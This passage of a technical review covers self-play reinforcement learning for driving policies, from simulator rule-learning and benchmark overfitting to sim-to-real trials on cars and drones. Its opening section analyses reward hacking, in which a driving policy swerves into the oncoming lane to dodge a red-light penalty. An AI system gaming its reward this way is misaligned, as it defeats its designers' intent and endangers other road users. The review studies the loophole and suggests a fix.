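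The group watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the vehicle had crossed the stop line before the light turned red but had not fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, while the Tartu simulator penalizes a vehicle only if it touches the line on red.

The remaining 16% were reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It worked as follows:

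1. The simulator represents a traffic light as a colored line across the lane that enters the junction.
2. A vehicle loses up to 1 point if its outline touches the line while it is red.
3. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane.
4. A vehicle that swerves into the oncoming lane just before the line therefore avoids the penalty, and reaches its next waypoint without waiting.

The reward only weakly discourages driving against the direction of a lane. If the simulator compares the vehicle's direction with that of the oncoming lane, the largest possible weight gives a penalty of about 0.025 per step of 0.1 seconds. Two seconds in that lane then add up to a penalty of 0.5, half the largest penalty for crossing the line. Half of the drivers in training had a weight no more than a tenth as large, so their penalty for the same two seconds was at most 0.05.

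Random signal timing cannot remove this loophole, because the gap beside the line is there whatever the light's state. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving through the junction itself on red. They cannot explain why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, since as far as they know it modeled the lights and the penalty much as they did. If 16% of violations on the testing routes were deliberate detours, those detours alone would give a rate of about 0.35, compared with Gigaflow's total of 0.01.

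### Why nothing made it stop at stop signs

The map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the developers treated every stop or yield line as a yield line and set no penalty for crossing it. A full stop from 10 m/s, with braking and acceleration of 3 m/s², delays a driver by about 3.3 seconds. Stopping at an empty junction prevents no collision, so training favoured driving through.

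The 117 stop-sign violations that the group reviewed mostly fit this explanation. In 62%, the policy had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created danger. A missing legal rule does not fully explain these cases, because the collision penalty should have discouraged them.

### Which rules emerged

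The group also built test scenes on the Tartu map and judged the Transformer's behavior by hand.

| Rule | Scenes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | 128 | One failure, though the policy moved over only 1–3 seconds before left turns |
| Give way when joining a main road | 63 | The car on the side road yielded in 41%; no collisions |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
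| Let a walking pedestrian cross | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, cut in front in 15% |

Turning from the correct lane emerged almost fully and collision avoidance mostly emerged, but right of way did not. The split at side roads is about what chance would produce. When the group hid the stop lines from the policy, the order of the two cars changed in only one of the 63 scenes. The cars handled each meeting successfully without using the marking that shows human drivers who should wait.

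Random reward weights did make some drivers more reckless than others. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only 19% of random pairs of drivers would include one. A policy trained among these drivers learns to expect both reckless and careful driving, but it does not learn to expect drivers who rely on a sign.

### Self-play policies among other kinds of drivers

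*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness more systematically with BehaviorBench, a benchmark that keeps the scene and the tested policy fixed and changes the other drivers. It has 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes and 1,000 selected for interaction between vehicles, for example because many paths cross or vehicles come within three seconds of colliding. A policy scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, comfort counts for 20% of the score, alignment with the lane for 50% and position in the lane for 30%. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs, so the benchmark tests how drivers negotiate with one another but can't test whether they obey signals.

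The main test subject was a policy that trained by self-play for 100 billion steps with a simple reward for reaching goals and avoiding collisions and road edges. On the interactive scenes, it did best among copies of itself:

| Surrounding traffic | Score | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 45.1 | 4.0% | 80.2% |
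| SMART, a model that imitates human drivers | 47.2 | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 21.2% | 63.7% |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 40.1 | 5.1% | 69.6% |

The scores are averages over three training runs, while the other columns appear to come from a single run. The 21.2% overstates the problem, because replayed drivers cannot react to the policy.

The Intelligent Driver Model is a better comparison because its cars at least brake for a vehicle ahead. Part of the increase could still come from harder traffic, which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed helps to check roughly. It collided in 0.9% of scenes among the self-play cars and 1.7% among the rule-based ones. Its collision rate about doubled, while the self-play policy's rose eightfold, so most of the self-play policy's increase probably comes from behaviour that works only with copies of itself.

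Throughout training, the policy's collision rate stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself and about ten times higher when it drove among rule-based cars, with no steady improvement. The gap was even larger when the reward included added terms for comfort and lane position.

This policy lacked Gigaflow's random reward weights, so its failure does not imply that Gigaflow would fail. Gigaflow had never trained with Intelligent Driver Model cars either, yet it avoided at-fault collisions in 98.4% of val14 scenes, compared with 91.5% for the policy from Distelzweig and colleagues. They regard random reward weights as an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

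Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *CounterPlay*. They trained a policy with random reward weights for the same 100 billion steps and ran it on BehaviorBench. On the interactive scenes, it averaged 58.5 across eight kinds of traffic, compared with about 45 for the simple policy. The two policies also differed in their rewards and controls, so the random weights may not explain the whole gain. The policy with random weights still scored between 49 and 68 depending on the traffic, and its most common failure was hesitation. It ran out of time in 23% of tests and caused a collision in about 4%.

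Another billion steps of ordinary self-play left the average almost unchanged, at 58.7. Wei and colleagues then trained the policy on failed tasks for the same number of steps. Their method returns to a moment before the failure and retries with five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It trains the policy to copy only the retries that succeed without causing new or earlier accidents for other vehicles. This raised the average to 66.6 and resolved 46% of the timeouts, compared with 5% for ordinary self-play. The policy could already drive more assertively, but ordinary training had not taught it when to do so.

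### What physical randomization cannot supply

Let ξ stand for everything physical that the simulator randomizes, such as vehicle sizes, acceleration and signal timing. At a side road without a traffic light, self-play drivers could settle on letting the main road go first or on letting the side road go first. If the reward ignores the sign and both orders cause the same delay, then

E_ξ[R | main road first] = E_ξ[R | side road first]

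where R is the total reward of the two drivers. Drawing ξ from a wider range changes both averages equally and gives the policy no reason to prefer the human rule. It could even favor a different one, such as letting the smaller car go first.

Randomization is more useful when the reward includes the rule, as it does for red lights. Random signals can then train the policy to follow that rule across different roads and situations, although the policy can also learn to exploit any loophole in it. If the reward omits a rule, randomizing the signals will not add it.

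### Adding rules and rule-based traffic

TerraZero includes more traffic rules in its reward. The penalty for crossing a stop line unlawfully is 5 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for reaching a goal. At a stop sign, a vehicle has to stay below a set speed for a random length of time before it may proceed. The policy receives an input indicating whether it still has to stop. The penalty provides the incentive that the Tartu policy lacked, but Wu and colleagues publish no rate of stop-sign violations.

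They also add drivers that follow fixed rules to the self-play traffic. Some use the Intelligent Driver Model in a default, assertive or cautious mode and can change mode during an episode. Others use a planner similar to PDM-Closed. These drivers cannot learn to cooperate with the policy, so a maneuver that depends on help from another copy of the policy should fail during training.

The benchmark results are consistent with this reasoning. TerraZero scored 70.87 on InterPlan, where the simple self-play policy from Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and Wu and colleagues did not train a version without the added traffic. InterPlan's cars also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which was used in TerraZero's training. BehaviorBench would be a better test because it includes kinds of drivers absent from that training, but Wu and colleagues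 did not run it.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, take conventions from human drivers instead. They start with a reference model that has learned from Waymo recordings to predict the next short movement of each road user. The self-play policy chooses among the same 200 movements. As in NOMAD, the training objective subtracts a penalty that ties the policy to a model of human driving. Here the penalty is β · D, where β sets the strength of the anchor and

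D(π, π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

measures how far the policy π departs from the reference model π_ref over the possible movements a. Suppose the reference model yields at a side road 95% of the time. A policy that yields 40% of the time has a D of about 1.15, while one that yields 90% of the time has a D of about 0.02. Even if both orders earn the same reward, the policy now has a reason to prefer the human one.

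On the 2024 edition of WOSAC, SPACeR scored 0.741 for vehicle realism, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. In an ablation, adding the term D raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while only rewarding movements for being likely under the reference model gave 0.69. Even a weak reference model, with a realism of 0.64, produced a policy with a realism of about 0.73.

The collision rate fell only slightly with greater realism, from 3.8% to 3.6%. TerraZero came within 0.001 of SPACeR's vehicle realism score without human driving data and collided in only 0.6% of cases. SPACeR's advantage is clearer for pedestrians and cyclists, whose habits are harder to express as a reward. Neither realism score directly measures whether a vehicle respects right of way.

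In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring compatibility with people. They anchored self-play to a small policy that imitates human drivers, then tested the trained policy among replayed human drivers. They did not randomize the physical world. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, and one trained on three hours cut them to 0.6%. Of the collisions that remained, 2% involved a change in speed above 15 mph (24 km/h), down from 23%. Departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with the 30-minute anchor.

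This is good evidence that a little human data can improve coordination, but on 200 especially difficult scenes the at-fault rate was still 2.1–2.8%. The policy observes only its own state and goal, nearby road users and road geometry, so it could learn to slow down at junctions like a person but not to obey a sign. When Wei and colleagues adapted the method to their own policy, it scored 69.9 on random scenes, compared with 68.2 for ordinary further training. On interactive scenes, both scored 58.7.

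### Code and policies open to checking

| Work | Public material |
|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Collision videos; Distelzweig and colleagues describe the system as closed-source |
| TerraZero | Project website with videos |
| Tartu policies | Online demonstration of one trained policy; the original PufferDrive code |
| BehaviorBench | Code, including the evaluator, and the simple self-play policy |
| SPACeR | Training settings; the GPUDrive simulator it uses |
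| Self-play with a little human data | Source code and videos |

The overfitting result is therefore the easiest for other groups to check. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their policies in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and Cornelisse and colleagues needed 15 hours on one consumer card. Gigaflow and TerraZero are harder to check because groups outside the two companies do not have their policies, and so cannot run them against BehaviorBench's other drivers or count how often they stop at a stop sign.

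## Trials on physical vehicles

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow only in simulation, and Wu and colleagues call moving TerraZero to a physical vehicle an open challenge. The evidence from physical vehicles therefore comes from other systems, tested on a model car, a research car, racing drones, a van, and cars running Xiaomi's self-play policy.

These trials test both vehicle control and decision-making in traffic. Good control means the vehicle moves as intended despite its real tires, motors and brakes, and good decision-making means the policy chooses well around real road users. A car could follow a path to within centimeters and still pull out in front of a truck. Randomizing dynamics mainly helps with control, while randomizing traffic signals and reward weights mainly affects decisions.

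### What the bicycle model leaves out

Friction limits a car's total acceleration, whatever its direction:

√(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ μg

Here μ is the friction coefficient between tires and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². Gigaflow's bicycle model instead caps braking at 5 m/s² and sideways acceleration at 4 m/s² separately, so a simulated car can reach both at once. The combined acceleration is 6.4 m/s², which a real car could reach only with a μ of at least 0.65. Dry asphalt usually provides that much grip, but packed snow does not. With a μ of 0.3, a car can brake at only 2.9 m/s² and needs about 68 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 40 m at Gigaflow's braking limit.

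Tires also deform in ordinary cornering, so the front wheels usually have to turn further than the geometry suggests. For a gentle curve of radius R, the steering angle is roughly

φ = L/R + K · a_lat

where L is the wheelbase and K depends on the tires and the distribution of weight. The bicycle model sets K to zero. Suppose K is 0.003 radians per m/s², and a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase corners at 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the extra angle is 11% of the geometric one. At 20 m/s, it is 44%, because the curve is wider and the geometric angle smaller. Gigaflow's random steering coefficient cannot reproduce this error. It changes how quickly sideways acceleration builds up, but not the curve that a given wheel angle produces.

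Randomizing the acceleration limit partly accounts for load. With the same motor force, a 1,500 kg car carrying 400 kg accelerates about 21% less, and the random limit includes reductions of that size. But load also changes each tire's grip, which the model leaves out. Braking also changes grip. If the center of mass is 0.55 m above the road, braking at 5 m/s² moves about 10% of the car's weight from the rear axle to the front, which leaves the rear tires with less grip. This matters most when a car brakes in a bend. The suspension affects how quickly the weight shifts and how much the body rolls.

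Gigaflow also doesn't simulate actuator delay. A command changes the acceleration within the same time step, and the random throttle coefficient changes only the strength of the response. Brakes that respond 0.2 seconds late add 4 m to the stopping distance from 20 m/s. A policy trained without delay may also keep correcting an error that its last command was about to fix, which makes the car weave.

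Randomizing a model's parameters cannot correct equations that leave out an effect. He and Xu similarly find that structural errors are the hardest to fix in robot simulators. In one of their examples, once a learned network had replaced the simulator's motor equations, policies transferred to a four-legged robot and could even get it up after a fall.

### A drifting model car

In *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) randomized tire forces directly. Their 1/10-scale car weighs 4.84 kg and has a separate motor for each wheel. The policy has to keep it sliding sideways along a set path, at the limit of what the tires can do.

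The simulator uses the Pacejka tire model, whose basic form is

F = N · D · sin(C · arctan(B · s))

Here F is the tire force, N the load on the wheel and s the slip. D sets the maximum grip, while B and C shape how the force rises and falls as slip increases. For each episode, B was drawn between 0.8 and 1.0, C between 2.0 and 2.5, and D between 0.3 and 0.4. At small slip the force is proportional to B · C · D, so the initial stiffness of the tires varied by a factor of about two.

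Training also randomized the path and the car's starting position and motion, and added a disturbance d to the tire forces:

d_{t+1} = 0.95 d_t + 0.1 ε_t

where ε is fresh random noise. Each disturbance takes about 14 steps to fade by half, so the policy has to cope with sustained pushes as well as momentary ones. Training took about 11 minutes on one graphics processor. The policy then drove the real car without further training, using positions from a motion-capture system. The errors below are root-mean-square distances from the path, with the mean and standard deviation of six runs.

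| Path | Simulation | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 0.138 ± 0.001 m | 0.221 ± 0.022 m |
| Track with varying curvature | 0.075 ± 0.002 m | 0.231 ± 0.037 m |

The error grew by 60% on the first path and tripled on the second. An error of 0.23 m is about two-thirds of the model car's wheelbase. The proportional error for a full-size car would be about 1.8 m, or half the width of a lane, although the model car was drifting, which is much harder than ordinary driving.

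The car nevertheless held its drift on both paths, good evidence that the control policy transferred. On the track with varying curvature, its left wheels turned faster, whereas in simulation the right wheels had turned faster. The policy was therefore responding to the real car's motion rather than repeating a sequence of commands that had worked in simulation.

Zhou and colleagues measured the contribution of each kind of randomization only in simulation. They ran each version of the policy 100 times on figure-of-eight paths, with a wider range of tire parameters than in training.

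| Training | Success rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 75% | 0.146 m |
| Fixed tire parameters | 73% | 0.158 m |
| No random starting states | 46% | 0.233 m |
| No disturbances | 80% | 0.159 m |
| No random paths | 73% | 0.222 m |

With 100 runs per version, differences of 2 or 5 points in the success rate could easily be chance. Randomizing the starting states clearly mattered, while randomizing the tire parameters made little measurable difference. Zhou and colleagues say that only the fully randomized policy worked on the real car, but they give no real-car scores for the others. If they are right, the disturbances were essential on the real car even though removing them did no apparent harm in simulation. In that case, simulated ablations, including Xiaomi's test of perturbations on nuPlan, may underestimate the value of randomization for a real car.

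### Aligning a real car with a simulated one

The policy does not have to master a real car's dynamics if another controller can make the car follow a simulated one. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, use this approach instead of randomizing dynamics:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to follow random paths with a simple bicycle model.
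2. A second network learns from that policy to predict the next four seconds of acceleration and steering.
3. On the road, a virtual car starts from the real car's position and speed. Every 0.1 seconds, it carries out the first predicted action.
4. One controller steers the real car along the virtual car's path, and another adjusts its speed.

The speed controller commands an acceleration of

a_real = a_virtual + 1.5 Δσ + 1.0 Δv

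Here Δσ is how far the real car trails its target point, which is one time step behind the virtual car, and Δv is how much too slow the real car is. A car that is 20 cm behind and 0.1 m/s too slow accelerates by an extra 0.4 m/s². If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for one step. If the real car overtakes the virtual car, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

Steinecker and colleagues tested the method on a research car called MuCAR-4. The car drove a closed, paved 1.9 km route at up to 11 m/s (40 km/h).

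| Difference from the virtual car | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the path | 6.8 cm | 50.0 cm |
| Sideways distance | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

The largest errors occurred as the car pulled away, and after that the sideways error stayed below 10 cm. This is strong evidence that conventional controllers can make up for a crude model in gentle driving. The policy could accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², well within the grip of ordinary tires on pavement.

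The results come from one drive of less than four minutes. Steinecker and colleagues say that the method is robust to changes in tires, friction and weather, but they did not vary any of these. They measured the real car's error relative to the virtual car, not the intended route, so if both cars cut a corner in the same way, the error would be zero. They did not run a policy trained with random dynamics on the same route, so the trial does not show which approach works better.

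The two approaches could also work together. A conditioned policy such as Gigaflow's needs its vehicle's response coefficients as input, and these are hard to measure on a real car. If the policy drove a virtual car, the developer would choose the coefficients and know them exactly. A modest acceleration limit would help a heavily loaded real car keep up with the virtual one.

Alignment fails when the real car cannot do what the virtual one does. If the virtual car brakes at 5 m/s² and the real one can only reach 2.9 m/s², the real car travels 4.2 m farther in two seconds, and no controller can make up that difference. Steinecker and colleagues acknowledge that a large mismatch, such as during drifting, could make their method fail. They suggest either using a better vehicle model or restarting the alignment when the sideways error becomes too large.

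### Racing drones

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested control and interaction together, though on a very different vehicle. Their 220 g drones flew three laps of a 75 m indoor course with seven gates, at speeds of up to 22 m/s. The policy learned entirely in simulation, with these random parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
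|---|---|
| Mass | ±5% |
| Inertia | ±10% |
| Body drag | ±10% |
| Thrust and torque coefficients | ±10% |
| Actuation delay | Up to 40 ms |

These ranges are much narrower than TerraZero's ±50%, but the drones are nearly identical. Their masses differ from the nominal value by at most 3 g, or 1.4%, so even a 5% range is more than wide enough. The delay is harder to handle, since a drone at top speed travels almost 90 cm in 40 ms. The policy does not receive these values as inputs, but it has a memory and could infer them from how the drone responds.

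| Race | Number of races | Course completed by the policy | Course completed by the human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 13 | 100% | – |
| Two drones, both flown by the policy | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three drones, all flown by the policy | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four drones, all flown by the policy | 3 | 91% | – |
| Policy against a human | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three policy drones against a human | 4 | 92% | 58% |

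The percentages are the average share of the race each drone completed before crashing or finishing. Thirteen solo flights without a crash are good evidence that control transferred from simulation to hardware. But Geles and colleagues did not fly a version trained without randomization, so the flights do not show how much randomization helped.

The races also provide some evidence that decisions transferred, because the policy had never trained against a person. But it raced a human only nine times, always against the same pilot, a five-time Swiss champion. The pilot also completed all ten solo flights. Motion capture gave the policy the position and speed of every drone, while the pilot steered by a video feed. Racing has no traffic lights or right of way. Every flight used the same course, so the trial did not test whether the policy could handle a new one.

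The reported halving of collisions comes from simulation, where Geles and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training opponents. Policies that trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but each completed only about 60% of the course when racing copies of itself. A policy that trained against its own earlier versions and 20 other policies completed about 90% with four drones and 56% with eight. As in BehaviorBench, much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar behavior, and randomizing mass and drag does not expose a policy to that.

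### A van, Xiaomi's cars and PlusAI's trucks

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran a CARLA-trained policy on a full-size electric van, a Ford E-Transit, in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy takes as input a top-down map of its surroundings, which CARLA supplies without error. On the van, a pretrained network labels the pixels of a forward-facing camera image, and a geometric formula projects the labeled pixels onto the ground. The projection is accurate only for points on a flat road surface, so it distorts anything tall.

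A second conversion turns the policy's output into physical commands that suit the van. It takes about 30 minutes of calibration and needs no recorded driving. Huang and colleagues argue that domain randomization cannot replace this step, because the same throttle setting produces different accelerations in different vehicles. Gigaflow's policy avoids part of this problem because its actions are changes in acceleration, in physical units, but a real car would still need a controller to produce them.

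The van followed another car, avoided obstacles and handled a stop sign without any training on real roads. These tasks tested both control and a few simple decisions. Huang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept, and ordinary traffic involves many more than these three types of scenario.

*DriveZero* reports the closest trial to a road test of Gigaflow's method. Xiaomi's developers trained a policy with self-play and domain randomization, then used it to drive real cars in dense traffic. They chose self-play because rule-based and replayed cars do not respond to the policy the way real drivers do. The policy takes objects, lanes and signal states as input, and is separate from the camera-only planner the developers also built.

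Unlike Gigaflow's policy, this one receives four earlier positions of other road users as well as their current ones, covering 0.8 seconds. This probably helps on real roads, because the policy can detect that a car ahead has begun to brake. For navigation, it receives two points on the route ahead, which move farther away as the car speeds up.

Xiaomi's trial is the most direct evidence that decisions learned through self-play can work among real drivers. It is weaker evidence about randomization, which was only one part of the training. To measure the effect of randomization, the developers would have to test a second policy, trained without it, on the same roads. Sisask and colleagues have so far reported only simulated tests of their Tartu policies.

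PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a company statement from March 2026, describes how the truck developer Plus uses self-play. The company says it extended the method from cars on local streets to heavy trucks on highways, and can randomize maps, starting conditions and the mix of traffic. It also makes conflicts more frequent, for example by having 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same time. Its driving system, SuperDrive, learns from these simulations and from more than 7 million miles of human driving. A separate safety layer checks planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one.

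PlusAI also says that the safety of SuperDrive's driving is "moving beyond human capability", but its statement includes no road-test results. The statement is evidence that a truck developer uses self-play, but not that the resulting policy drives safely.

All these hardware results come from the groups that built the systems. Independent checks are rare elsewhere in robotics too. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers, none on driving, and found no independent replication that met their definition. Only 15 of the claims had both a controlled comparison and a measure of how much the results varied.

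### Connecting a self-play policy to cameras

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs an object-level policy on camera images without first producing the list of objects that the policy expects. The policy, trained by self-play in the TerraZero simulator, condenses the nearby road into 64 numbers and the nearby road users into another 64. *TerraTransfer* freezes the policy and trains a camera network to supply these numbers directly.

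Training uses 1.83 million nuPlan frames for which both the images and the objects are available. It minimizes

D(π_objects, π_camera) + 0.5 · S

where D measures how far the two versions differ in their choice of action, with the same formula as SPACeR's penalty. S measures whether scenes that look alike to the original policy also look alike to the camera version. The recorded driver's path plays no part in this.

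The self-play stage randomizes dynamics as widely as TerraZero does. Vehicle sizes vary less, from 3.5 to 5.5 m long and 1.5 to 2.5 m wide, because the policy controls only cars.

The tests were run in HUGSim, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from reconstructions of recorded streets, rather than on physical vehicles. HUGSim's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety and comfort with the share of the route completed. In *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the system, the camera policy scored 0.548 across 436 scenarios. The original policy scored 0.562 with perfect information about objects and roads, and the best earlier camera-based system scored 0.428.

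Switching to cameras causes only a small loss, partly because training included 300,000 frames generated by HUGSim, the simulator used for testing. On the 88 scenarios from the nuScenes dataset, the original policy scored 0.647, while the camera policy scored 0.636 with those frames and 0.574 without them. A car with new cameras in a new city might perform worse by a similar amount until its developers collected suitable frames.

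Xiong and colleagues also tested the frozen policy on the same nuScenes scenarios using a list of objects from a perception system, and it scored only 0.361. A policy such as Gigaflow's could therefore lose much of its skill on a real car, even if its control of the vehicle transferred perfectly. However, this result comes from one perception system with limited training, and a carmaker's own system might do much better.

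The most extreme scenarios distort the overall scores because some contain vehicles that hit the tested car whatever it does. A policy that accelerates straight ahead without reacting to anything scored 0.227 on these scenarios, while the camera policy, which tends to wait, scored 0.162, even though waiting would usually be the better choice on a real road.

Object-level training also leaves out information that drivers use. The simulated cars have no brake lights, and nobody gives hand signals. The simulator in the first version of the system only partly supported junctions with traffic lights, and Xiong and colleagues say that the policy had yet to learn complex right-of-way rules. Conversely, the original policy sometimes receives information that the camera can't capture. It may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and the camera network then has to learn to brake in response to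 an image that shows no pedestrian.
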